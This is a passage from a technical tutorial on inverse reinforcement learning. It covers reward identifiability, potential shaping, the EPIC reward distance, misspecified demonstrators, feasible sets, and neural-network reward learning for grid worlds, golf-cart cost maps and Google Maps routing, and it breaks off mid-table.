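$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

We know the policy and the transition probabilities, but the data don't determine the soft value function $V$. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that for any function $V$, exactly one reward has $V$ as its soft value function and produces the observed policy.

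Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities. That leaves $n$ free values, one per state.

At the start, the commuter takes A 60% of the time and the harbour road 40%. At the harbour, the split is 75% for B and 25% for C. With $\sigma = \gamma = 1$ and a value of zero at the office, three choices of $V$ give these rewards:

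| Value at start, harbour | Route A | Harbour road | B from harbour | C from harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.59, −1.50 | −1.10 | 0 | −1.79 | −2.89 |
| 0, 0 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| 0, 5 | −0.51 | −5.92 | 4.71 | 3.61 |

All three rewards predict the commuter's behaviour perfectly. The top row shows the reward fitted earlier with toll and ferry weights. In the middle row, each reward is the logarithm of the action's probability, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. This estimator is always available and always fits, but it contains only what we could have learned by copying the commuter. In the bottom row, the ferry has a high reward and the road to it has a very low one.

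The rows differ by potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each move, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Along a trajectory the intermediate potentials cancel, and only the terms for the first and last states remain. The commuter's choice of route affects neither term, so shaping can move reward between the harbour road and the ferry without changing which route is better.

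The two-weight model in the previous section had a unique maximum because it could not represent the other rows. It had no feature for the harbour road, so it fixed that road's reward at zero, although nothing in the trips supports this value. A neural network that can give each move its own reward could produce any of the three rows.

### Assumptions that settle the reward

Econometricians usually remove the freedom by choosing, in each state, a reference action whose reward they know. In the example, suppose we know that the reward is 0 for the harbour road and $-1.79$ for B. We can then calculate the value of the harbour from the probability of B, $-1.79 - \ln 0.75 = -1.50$. The probability of the harbour road then gives the value of the start, and the formula gives the remaining rewards.

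A wrong reference does not worsen the fit. If we assume that B has a reward of zero, the formula still reproduces all the probabilities, but it gives route A a reward of +0.69, as if the commuter enjoyed paying the toll. Rawat and Rust warn for this reason that the assumption is far from innocuous. The assumption is easier to defend when the person can opt out. Rawat and Rust discuss a 2026 study of serial fiction by Lee and colleagues, in which readers can always stop reading and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero.

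Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. If someone walking across a grid is rewarded for the squares they stand on, and not for the moves they make, then any preference between two moves must come from where the moves lead. For any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,b)\big] V(s') = \sigma \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

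If the walker steps left three times as often as right, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the left square's value must exceed the right square's by $\ln 3 / 0.9 = 1.22$. Equations like this usually outnumber the states, so they may have no solution. In that case, no state-only reward explains the behaviour.

Even when a state-only reward can explain the behaviour, it may not be unique. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, depending on the action. If each action in a state always leads to the same next state, a state-only reward is determined up to an added constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Suppose a walker on a grid coloured like a chessboard must move up, down, left or right at every step. Black squares lead only to white squares and white squares only to black ones, so no chain joins the two colours.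 We can then add 1 to the reward of every black square and subtract 1.11 from that of every white one without changing the walker's behaviour. If the walker may also stand still, each square leads to both colours, so chains connect all the squares and the reward is determined up to a constant.

With random outcomes, the same result holds if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. AIRL, a neural-network method that includes a shaping term in its model, also relies on state-only rewards to separate that term from the reward. Assuming state-only rewards is reasonable for a robot that has to reach a place, but not for the commuter, because tolls and ferries depend on the route. Rawat and Rust think economic applications rarely satisfy this assumption.

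The remaining option is to collect more evidence, such as the commuter's choices after the road network changes. Suppose a new bridge connects the harbour road directly to the office, and the commuter now uses that road on 75% of trips instead of 40%. The odds of choosing the road are now three to one, so its reward is higher than route A's by $\ln 3 = 1.10$. Before the change, the odds were two to three, so the total for the road and whatever followed the harbour was 0.41 lower than A's. The harbour's value must therefore be −1.50. The data still cannot determine a constant added to both choices at the start, because every trip includes it once.

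Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. For example, the choices of an agent who cares little about the future mostly reflect immediate rewards, so comparing them with a more patient agent's choices separates immediate rewards from later ones. In practice, these differences must be large. If the agents' transition probabilities and discount factors are nearly the same, the equations for the value function $V$ are close to redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

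A deadline can replace a second environment as a way to identify the reward. The choice at the last step before the deadline depends only on the immediate reward and a known final reward. The earlier the choice, the more future rewards it also depends on. If the reward function is the same at every step, and the available actions produce sufficiently varied patterns of state visits, this change in behaviour over time determines the reward up to a constant.

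### When the ties matter

Someone who only wants a machine to copy the commuter on the same roads may not care which reward is right, because all three rewards in the table make route A the best choice.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument precise. Assuming unlimited data, it describes each data source by the changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged, and each use of a reward by the changes that leave the result unchanged. A data source is good enough for a use if every reward change that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result unchanged.

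| What the observer knows exactly | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| A softmax policy | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
| An error-free ranking of whole trajectories | At least the scale, some potential shaping, and the rewards of unreachable moves |

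Noisy comparisons show more than error-free ones because their error rate depends on how much two options differ. An error-free ranking shows only the order of the options, just as the commuter who always takes A shows only that A is best.

How much the ambiguity matters also depends on how the reward function is used. For almost every data source that Skalse and colleagues examine, the remaining ambiguity does not prevent computing an optimal policy for the same environment. The main exception is error-free comparisons, which give only an order of preference, and an order alone does not determine how to act when outcomes are uncertain. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for imitation on the same roads, provided the model of the demonstrator is correct.

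Reward functions that fit old behaviour equally well can make different predictions when the environment changes. In the new bridge example, the harbour road now leads straight to the office, but we have only the commuter's old trips. All three reward functions in the table fit those trips equally well, yet the top row predicts that the commuter takes the harbour road on 75% of trips, the middle row predicts 40%, and the bottom row predicts less than 1%.

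Not every change has this effect. If route C closes and nothing else changes, the rewards in all three rows predict that the commuter takes route A on two thirds of trips. The remaining actions still lead to the same places, so the shaping still cancels. Rawat and Rust cite results by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues that some predictions about changed conditions are the same for every tied reward. An inferred reward is therefore safer for predicting the effect of removing an option than the effect of changing where an option leads.

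The usual claim that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment is true if the reward is a function of the state, the action and the next state, because the potential term can then depend on where the agent arrives. In the bottom row, −5 of the harbour road's reward is a penalty for arriving at the harbour, which the bridge would avoid. But the table stores one number for the road, wherever it leads. A reward that also depended on the next state could keep the penalty separate, but the old trips never show the harbour road leading to the office, so they provide no evidence about the reward for that move.

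Rewards that depend on the next state add another ambiguity. In the tunnel example, the reward is 0 on clear days and −4 on busy days, and half the days are busy. The driver's choices depend only on the average, −2, so rewards of +10 on clear days and −14 on busy days fit them equally well. If only one day in ten is busy, the true average becomes −0.4, but the alternative rewards average 7.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected value wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones. They note that a result this strong depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Such a reward comes with no guarantee in a simulator whose physics differ slightly from the real world. The behavior it leads to there depends on which of the rewards that fit the data equally well the algorithm tends to choose.

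### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two rewards number by number is misleading if shaped and rescaled copies count as the same reward. The common alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this can make a good reward look bad if the training goes wrong, or a bad reward look good if its faults do not show in the test environment. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

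Their distance, called EPIC, compares the rewards directly. It first removes the shaping by replacing each reward $R$ with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters inside the expectation stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving a state, it lowers the average reward for leaving that state by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term for $s'$ cancels changes to the reward for arriving in a state, and the last term removes constant shifts. All shaped copies of a reward therefore have the same standard version.

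The second step removes the effect of scale by computing the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of moves. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites. *STARC* (2023) equivalently describes it as half the distance between the two standard versions after each is divided by its size.

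In the example with three states, suppose the user's rewards for arriving at A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned ones are 2, 0 and 1. If all moves count equally, the correlation and the EPIC distance are both 0.5, so EPIC detects the swap between B and C even though the agent goes to A under either set of rewards. Rewards of 20, 10 and 0 would have a distance of 0 from the user's.

A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose. If we optimise reward $R_B$ but judge the result by $R_A$, the loss is at most

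$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B).$$

Here $K$ measures how much more often the two optimal policies make certain moves than those moves appear in the chosen set. The bound holds even in environments where nobody has tested the reward, but it can be very loose. With ten states, four actions and equal weight on all moves, $K$ can reach 400. If every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy can lose more than 20, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.0003. A large distance also does not prove that an agent would do badly. In Gleave and colleagues' example, actions have no influence on what happens next, so every policy earns the same, however different the rewards are.

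Researchers can compute a learned reward's distance to the true reward only if they know the true reward, which usually means on a benchmark. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and looking for clusters. Agreement is some evidence that a reward is correct, but methods that share a wrong model of the demonstrator could all learn the same wrong reward.

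### When the demonstrator does not fit the model

The discussion so far has assumed that the demonstrator follows the softmax model. If that assumption is wrong, the MLE converges, as data increase, on the parameters whose predictions are closest to the demonstrator's actual behaviour in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of true to predicted probabilities. These parameters may not describe what the demonstrator wants.

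For example, suppose the commuter's true weights are −1 for a toll and −3 for a ferry. On four days out of five the commuter takes the best route, A, and on the fifth picks one of the three at random. The long-run shares are 86.7% for A and 6.7% each for B and C. The softmax model can match these shares exactly, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the model of behaviour is right. It does so with a toll weight of 0 and a ferry weight of −2.56. The toll weight is 0 because the commuter takes C as often as B, even though the commuter does mind tolls.

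Route A is still the best route under the fitted weights. Skalse and Abate study this kind of robustness in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They find that the Boltzmann-rational model still leads to optimal policies under many kinds of wrong assumption about the demonstrator. A model that assumes perfect optimality has no such robustness, and the maximum causal entropy model is in between.

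*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the Boltzmann model is robust to a demonstrator in this sense if and only if the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often. The commuter with random days meets both conditions, but a maximum causal entropy demonstrator may fail the second, because a state with many mediocre options can have a higher soft value than a state with one good option.

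A wrong rationality parameter does even less harm. If we assume $\beta = 1$ and the true value is 2, the fit doubles every reward, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. The random days do more harm, because the fitted weights rate B and C equally, although C costs the commuter an extra toll. Finding the best policy for the old environment is a weak test, because a reward can give the right best policy and still be wrong about all the others.

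Choices alone also cannot reveal both the demonstrator's reward and the demonstrator's beliefs. If a commuter avoids the ferry because she wrongly thinks it often breaks down, the fitted reward will wrongly include a dislike of the ferry. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the reward is known instead, beliefs can be inferred from choices. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis servers, who presumably want to win the game. With the reward set to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the servers' choices reveal how they think serve direction affects their chances.

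### Several people in one data set

The model also fails when the data pool people with different aims. Suppose one commuter takes A on 90% of trips and B and C on 5% each, while another takes B on 90% and A and C on 5% each. The fitted weights are 0 for a toll and −2.89 for a ferry for the first commuter, and the reverse for the second. If each supplies half of the data, a single fit gives both features a weight of −2.25. These weights describe someone who dislikes tolls and ferries equally and is indifferent between A and B, which is true of neither commuter.

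The expectation-maximisation method of Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, which separated drivers and puddle-avoiders in the previous section, deals with this by fitting several rewards at once. Let $\rho_j$ be the share of demonstrators in group $j$, and $\theta_j$ the group's reward parameters. The expectation step computes the probability that demonstration $i$ came from group $j$:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_t \pi_{\theta_j}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\sum_k \rho_k \prod_t \pi_{\theta_k}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}.$$

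The maximisation step counts demonstration $i$ with weight $z_{ij}$ when refitting group $j$'s reward, and sets $\rho_j$ to the average of these weights.

Given the two commuters' rewards, a single trip on A has a 95% probability of coming from the first commuter, and a single trip on C is equally likely to have come from either. If the same person makes five trips, four on A and one on C, the odds are about 100,000 to one that this person is the first commuter.

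The method requires a record of which trips the same person made. An anonymous list of single trips provides only the totals, which are 47.5% for A, 47.5% for B and 5% for C. The average commuter's reward reproduces these totals exactly, so a model with two groups cannot achieve a higher likelihood than a model with one, even with unlimited data. Longer trajectories help because they contain several choices by the same person. Even if every trip is assigned to the correct group, each group's reward is as underdetermined as a single demonstrator's would be.

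### Keeping the whole set of rewards

An algorithm can return every reward compatible with the behaviour, called the feasible set, instead of adding assumptions until one reward remains. The version for an optimal expert goes back to the linear inequalities of Ng and Russell. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) also defines a version for imperfect experts, which contains every reward under which the expert's shortfall from the optimum lies between two known limits. If those limits are correct, the true reward is always in the set. However, the paper argues that the feasible set has limitations, including implementation problems, and that IRL needs a more powerful solution concept.

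Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use feasible sets to learn from several imperfect people who share the same goal. For each demonstrator $k$ they need a number $\epsilon_k$, an upper limit on how far that person falls short of the optimum. A reward is feasible if

$$\max_{d} \; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

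where $d_k$ lists how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and $d$ ranges over all such lists that some policy can produce. They fix the scale of the rewards, since otherwise shrinking every reward would satisfy any limit. No softmax is involved, so the method doesn't need a model of how people make mistakes.

To simplify the commuter example, suppose the costs of a toll and a ferry add up to 1. The original commuter takes A, B and C on 60%, 30% and 10% of trips. If we know that this commuter's average cost is within 0.2 of the best possible, the toll's cost must lie between 0.29 and 0.62. A second commuter with the same preferences takes A on 90% of trips and B on 10%. If we know that this commuter's average cost is within 0.05 of the best possible, the toll's cost must lie between 0.25 and 0.53. Together, the two commuters leave a range of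 0.29 to 0.53. The earlier MLE, rescaled so that the two costs add up to 1, gives 0.38, which is inside this range. But the range also includes costs just above 0.5, for which the ferry route would be better than the toll route.

Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues show that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator often does things that no earlier demonstrator did and has a small enough $\epsilon_k$. They also bound how badly the true optimal policy can score under any reward left in the set. The bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. If the demonstrators vary enough, it can be small even when none of them is close to optimal.

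They then compare the feasible-set method with maximum likelihood, which tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. For a maximum-entropy estimator that assigns each demonstrator a rationality parameter based on $\epsilon_k$, they construct data sets on which the feasible-set bound is arbitrarily small, but the policy that is optimal under the estimated reward still falls short by a fixed amount. This proves that the failure can occur but doesn't show that it is common. The feasible-set method also outperformed the baselines in their experiments on a grid world and on fine-tuning language models.

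The weak point is the choice of $\epsilon_k$, because the constraints can exclude the true reward if it is too low and exclude very little if it is too high. The constraints also don't determine which reward in the set to use. The set can contain a constant reward, which explains any behaviour, and a solver may return it. Kim and colleagues therefore add criteria for choosing a reward, including one related to Lazzati and Metelli's use of the set's centre as its representative.

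## From hand-built features to a neural network

A weighted sum of features assumes that each feature adds the same amount of reward whatever the other features are. Suppose a commuter's reward is 0 for the back road, which has no toll or ferry, −1 for a route with a toll, −1 for a route with a ferry, and −5 for a route with both, because two queues make the commuter late for work. A weighted sum that fits the first three routes must give the fourth a reward of −2. Observing more trips would not correct this, because no setting of the two weights gives all four routes the right reward.

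### Conjunctions and Gaussian processes

One remedy is a third feature, a logical conjunction that equals 1 only when a route has both a toll and a ferry. With a weight of −3, it brings the total to −5. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) and Choi and Kim (2013) developed algorithms that search for useful conjunctions of simple features while fitting the reward, so nobody has to think of them beforehand. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) point out in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of this kind is always piecewise constant. It can jump at a threshold but cannot rise smoothly, and a rule that combines many features may need a very large number of conjunctions.

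Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a model that assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. The algorithm learns the rewards $u$ at a limited number of inducing points, which are often the feature values of the states the demonstrator visited. It computes the reward of any other state, with features $f$, from its similarity to those points:

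$$r(f) = K_{f,u}^{\top} K_{u,u}^{-1}\, u, \qquad k(f,f') = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j (f_j - f'_j)^2\Big).$$

The function $k$, written here without a small noise term, measures the similarity of two feature vectors. $K_{f,u}$ contains the similarities between the new state and the inducing points, and $K_{u,u}$ contains those among the inducing points. The algorithm also learns each $\lambda_j$. If $\lambda_j$ is zero, feature $j$ has no effect on the reward, so the learned values indicate which features matter to the demonstrator.

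For example, suppose the only feature is a square's distance from a fountain, and the inducing points have a reward of 1 at 0 metres and −1 at 2 metres. With $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both 1, the formula gives a reward of 0.65 at half a metre, 0 at one metre and practically 0 at ten metres. No inducing point is near ten metres, so the model returns its default there, which is not evidence that the demonstrator is indifferent at that distance.

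Levine and colleagues choose $u$ and the similarity settings by maximizing the log-likelihood of the demonstrations plus the log-probability of those values under the Gaussian process prior. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), a linear reward needed fewer examples than the more flexible Gaussian process when suitable features were available, but the Gaussian process could work with much less expressive features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) stacks several Gaussian processes so that the lower layers learn features for the upper ones, with the aim of learning complex rewards from few demonstrations.

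### What a network adds, and what a query costs

A neural network also learns its own features. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function, often $\max(0, x)$. A large enough network can approximate practically any reward function of its inputs. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Grubb and Bagnell, and separately Bradley, used networks for IRL in 2010, training them with the maximum-margin objective to turn sensor data into costs. In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues instead trained a network on the maximum-entropy likelihood, which they could differentiate exactly with respect to the network's weights.

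| Reward family | What it can represent | Work to look up one state's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | A fixed contribution from each feature | One multiplication per feature |
| Conjunctions | Steps, with one value for each combination | One check per learned conjunction |
| Gaussian process | Mostly smooth functions of the features | One comparison per inducing point |
| Neural network | Almost any function, with enough units | One pass through the network |

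Wulfmeier and colleagues stress that the time needed to query a neural network reward does not depend on the number of demonstrations. A Gaussian process needs more inducing points as the reward becomes more complex, and each one slows every query.

The fixed amount of computation a network needs per query can still be large. In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo applied the same method to people walking through a business centre in Osaka. Their network takes 75 hand-built features, such as the positions and speeds of neighbouring pedestrians, and has hidden layers of 4,096 and 2,048 units, so each query takes about 8.7 million multiplications. A Gaussian process with 1,000 inducing points would need about 75,000 to compare the features, so the network would need fewer multiplications only if the Gaussian process had more than 100,000 inducing points. In training, the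 network needs less computation from a smaller number of inducing points, because a Gaussian process also has to invert $K_{u,u}$, and that work grows with the cube of the number of points.

### Training the network on visitation counts

The training algorithm of Wulfmeier and colleagues, Maximum Entropy Deep IRL, repeats the backward and forward passes of the linear method and puts a network before and after them:

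1. Give the network's weights starting values.
2. Run the network on the features of every state to get a reward for each.
3. Run soft value iteration on these rewards to get a policy. Where an action has several possible outcomes, this step averages over them, as in the causal-entropy method.
4. Follow the policy forward from the start to get the expected visitation counts $\mathbb{E}[\mu]$.
5. Compute the log-likelihood by multiplying the log-probability of each action by the number of times the demonstrator took it, and adding up the results.
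6. Subtract the expected visitation counts from the observed ones, $\mu_D$.
7. Use backpropagation to turn this difference into a gradient for every weight.
8. Change the weights along the gradient and return to step 2.

Steps 6 and 7 are the two factors of the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial r(s;\theta)}{\partial \theta}.$$

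The difference in counts is the error signal at the network's output. If the demonstrator visits a state more often than the model predicts, that state's reward should rise. Backpropagation computes how much each weight affects that reward. For a network with a single linear output and no hidden layer, the derivative of the reward with respect to the weights is the list of features, and the gradient reduces to that of Ziebart and colleagues.

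A tiny network for the commuter's original three routes has one hidden unit, $h = \max(0,\, w_T T + w_F F)$, where $T$ and $F$ are 1 if the route has a toll or a ferry, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is $r = v h$. The starting values are $w_T = w_F = 1$ and $v = -1$.

| Route | Reward | Observed trips | Expected trips | Error signal | Reward after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
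| A (toll) | −1 | 6 | 4.223 | +1.777 | −0.93 |
| B (ferry) | −1 | 3 | 4.223 | −1.223 | −1.24 |
| C (both) | −2 | 1 | 1.554 | −0.554 | −2.17 |

Raising the toll weight by 1 lowers the rewards of routes A and C by 1 each, so the gradient for the toll weight is −(1.777 − 0.554) = −1.223. The same reasoning gives a gradient of 1.777 for the ferry weight and −0.554 for $v$. A step of size 0.1 raises the log-likelihood from −9.62 to −9.21, and the maximum is −8.98.

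With hidden layers, the log-likelihood is no longer concave in the weights, so gradient ascent can get stuck. If both $w_T$ and $w_F$ start out negative, the hidden unit outputs zero for every route and all three gradients are zero. The log-likelihood then stays at −10.99, its value when all routes are equally likely. Larger networks have many hidden units, so one that always outputs zero matters less, but the result can still depend on the starting weights.

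### Weight decay as a prior

Wulfmeier and colleagues do not maximise the likelihood alone. Their objective is

$$\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid r_\theta) + \log P(\theta),$$

where the second term is weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The usual squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. If each weight has a prior with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the term adds $-\theta/s^2$ to that weight's gradient. The trained network is therefore a MAP estimate, as the paper itself describes it.

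This prior is harder to interpret than one placed directly on rewards. In the tiny network, doubling $w_T$ and $w_F$ and halving $v$ leaves all three rewards unchanged but raises the sum of squared weights from 3 to 8.25, so the prior makes the second setting much less likely. The prior applies to the weights, and which rewards it favours depends on the network's design.

### Two grid worlds

Wulfmeier and colleagues measured success by expected value difference (EVD):

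$$\text{EVD} = V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\hat{\pi}).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the true reward $r$, $\hat{\pi}$ is the optimal policy for the learned reward, and both values are calculated with the true reward. In the courtyard, the pavement route is worth 6.2 and the grass route 5.0, so a learned reward that leads the robot across the grass has an EVD of 1.2. Any learned reward that keeps the robot on the pavement route has an EVD of 0, even one that penalises reaching the door. The researchers therefore also tested each reward on new, randomly generated maps, where a reward that produces the best route on the original map without capturing the true reward is more likely to fail.

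The first benchmark, Objectworld, is a 32×32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The agent can move in four directions or stay still. A cell has a positive reward if it is within 3 cells of an object of the first colour and within 2 cells of one of the second. It has a negative reward if only the first condition holds, and zero reward otherwise. The features give the distance to the nearest object of each colour. To imitate an imperfect expert, the researchers sampled demonstrations from the optimal policy but made 30% of the actions random.

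The linear reward could not capture this rule. The Gaussian process found a good reward from few demonstrations, while the network, which had two hidden layers, needed more demonstrations to match it. Choi and Kim had reported that their conjunctions performed about as well as the Gaussian process, unsurprisingly, since the rule is itself a conjunction of two thresholds. When the researchers added irrelevant colours, the network overfitted slightly more than the Gaussian process.

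In the second benchmark, Binaryworld, every cell is red or blue at random, and the features are the colours of the nine cells in a 3×3 block. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the cells can express this reward. Averaged over all patterns with $k$ blue cells, a weighted sum is linear in $k$, whereas the true reward is zero up to three, positive at four, negative at five, and zero from six onwards. If the rewards are 1 and −1 and all 512 patterns are equally common, the best weighted sum explains only about 5% of the variation in reward.

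A network needs just four hidden units:

$$r = \max(0,k-3) - 3\max(0,k-4) + 3\max(0,k-5) - \max(0,k-6).$$

Wulfmeier and colleagues count 512 patterns, and conjunctions would need a separate term for each. The Gaussian process produced a reward map that was too smooth, because similar features do not imply similar rewards in this task. Changing a single cell can turn the best reward into the worst, while two patterns with four blue cells each can differ in eight cells and have the same reward. The network clearly outperformed the other three methods on both the training maps and new ones.

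In both benchmarks, the hand-built features already contained the information that determines the reward. A further test instead gave a five-layer network only a raw map of which objects were in which cells. The first two layers were convolutional, applying the same 3×3 filters at every position, so the network could learn spatial features such as "blue cells nearby". It needed more demonstrations because it had more parameters, but its performance approached that of the network with hand-built features as the number of demonstrations grew. It could not have outperformed that network, because the hand-built features were perfect for these tasks. Two layers of 3×3 filters cover only a 5×5 block, which is enough for Binaryworld but too small for Objectworld, where objects three cells away can affect the reward.

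### Cost maps for driving

With real sensor data, nobody knows the perfect features. In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) trained networks to produce cost maps (a cost is a negative reward) for a golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England. Thirteen people drove the cart over a year, covering more than 120 km, and the researchers cut the recordings into over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each.

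Laser scanners on the cart measured its surroundings. The network's input covered a 25-metre square divided into 10,000 cells and included each cell's average height, its variance in height, and whether the scanners could see it. The team compared the network with a cost function that it had carefully designed by hand and was using on its vehicles. This function treated cells with a high variance in height as obstacles and unseen cells as impassable, and widened every obstacle by the radius of the cart.

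The team tried three networks. The standard one had trouble far from the cart, where laser measurements are sparse. The second used pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area. Pooling made the network less sensitive to sparse data but lost the exact position of obstacles. The third, a multi-scale network, combined a branch with pooling and one without.

| | Hand-made | Standard | Pooling | Multi-scale |
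|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood of test drives | 78.13 | 69.35 | 69.73 | 65.39 |
| Distance between predicted and actual paths | 0.284 | 0.221 | 0.230 | 0.200 |
| Safe paths wrongly rejected | 44.1% | 47.1% | 100% | 20.6% |

Lower is better in every row. For the last row, the researchers added artificial paths that ended in collisions and set the cost threshold low enough to reject all of them. All three networks predicted human driving better than the hand-made costs, but only the multi-scale network was better at telling safe paths from colliding ones. So a network can have a higher likelihood and still be less useful to a planner.

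The two methods differed more when a sensor was faulty. Tilting one scanner by one degree made flat ground ahead look uneven, and the hand-made cost function then rejected 97.1% of safe paths, compared with 52.5% for the multi-scale network. The network could learn from the demonstrations that people drive over ground that looks like this.

The test results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers randomly assigned overlapping pieces of the route to the training and test sets. The 25,000 pieces of 15 metres add up to 375 km, three times the distance driven, so many of them overlap. People also mostly drive down the middle of a path, so the networks had little evidence about its edges and blurred the costs around obstacles. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest adding examples of collisions.

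### Route planning for the whole world

The golf cart's maps had 10,000 cells, while the road graph of Google Maps has about 200 million states. In general, the work in one sweep of value iteration is proportional to the square of the number of states, as Rawat and Rust note. A sweep takes less work on a road graph because each turn leads to one known road, but planning must still be repeated after every change to the reward during training.

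In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) reduced this computation by dividing the world into regions and training a separate reward for each, using only trips from that region. They also merged road segments that have only one way onward and split junctions with unusually many exits. Together, these two changes to the graph made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on accuracy. Merging sums the features of the merged segments, which is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a network.

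Barnes and colleagues also initialize the planner's backward pass with the value of the best path from each state, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. The usual pass starts at the destination and needs many sweeps before values reach distant roads. Their change made training 16% faster without loss of accuracy.

Their main algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, assumes that drivers choose probabilistically among all paths for the next $H$ moves, favoring better ones, and then follow the best path. An unlimited $H$ gives the maximum-entropy model, $H = 1$ gives the likelihood of Ramachandran and Amir, and $H = 0$ gives margin planning. Setting $H = 10$ gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby options and approximating the rest.

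A limited horizon also avoids a failure of the maximum-entropy model on road networks, where routes can go round in circles. If every junction has two onward roads, each extra move doubles the number of routes. When each road has a reward of $-0.5$, each move also multiplies the weight of a single route by 0.61. The total weight of routes of a given length therefore grows by 21% per move, and the normaliser, which sums over all lengths, is infinite. The sum is finite only if the reward per road is below $-\ln 2 \approx -0.69$. Barnes and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the training loss when rewards came close to zero, and proved that this divergence is the cause.

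Training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work split across many. Using the model takes little computation because the reward of each turn does not depend on the destination. Google can compute each reward once, store it and answer requests with an ordinary route search. With a policy, the choice of turn would have to be computed separately for every destination.

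Only the lower end of the reported 16–24% improvement in route quality is a worldwide figure. The share of car trips worldwide for which the predicted route exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The 24.1% gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, for which the researchers had no worldwide data. Both gains are relative to a baseline that chose the fastest route after applying hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

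The 360 million parameters are also not the weights of a giant neural network. Nearly all of them are separate numbers, one for each permitted move between road segments. The network has about 144,000 parameters across all regions, in hidden layers of 18 units. Barnes and colleagues compared the parts in nine metropolitan areas, from Cairo to Syracuse:

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Car routes matched | Two-wheeler routes matched |
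|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route with penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
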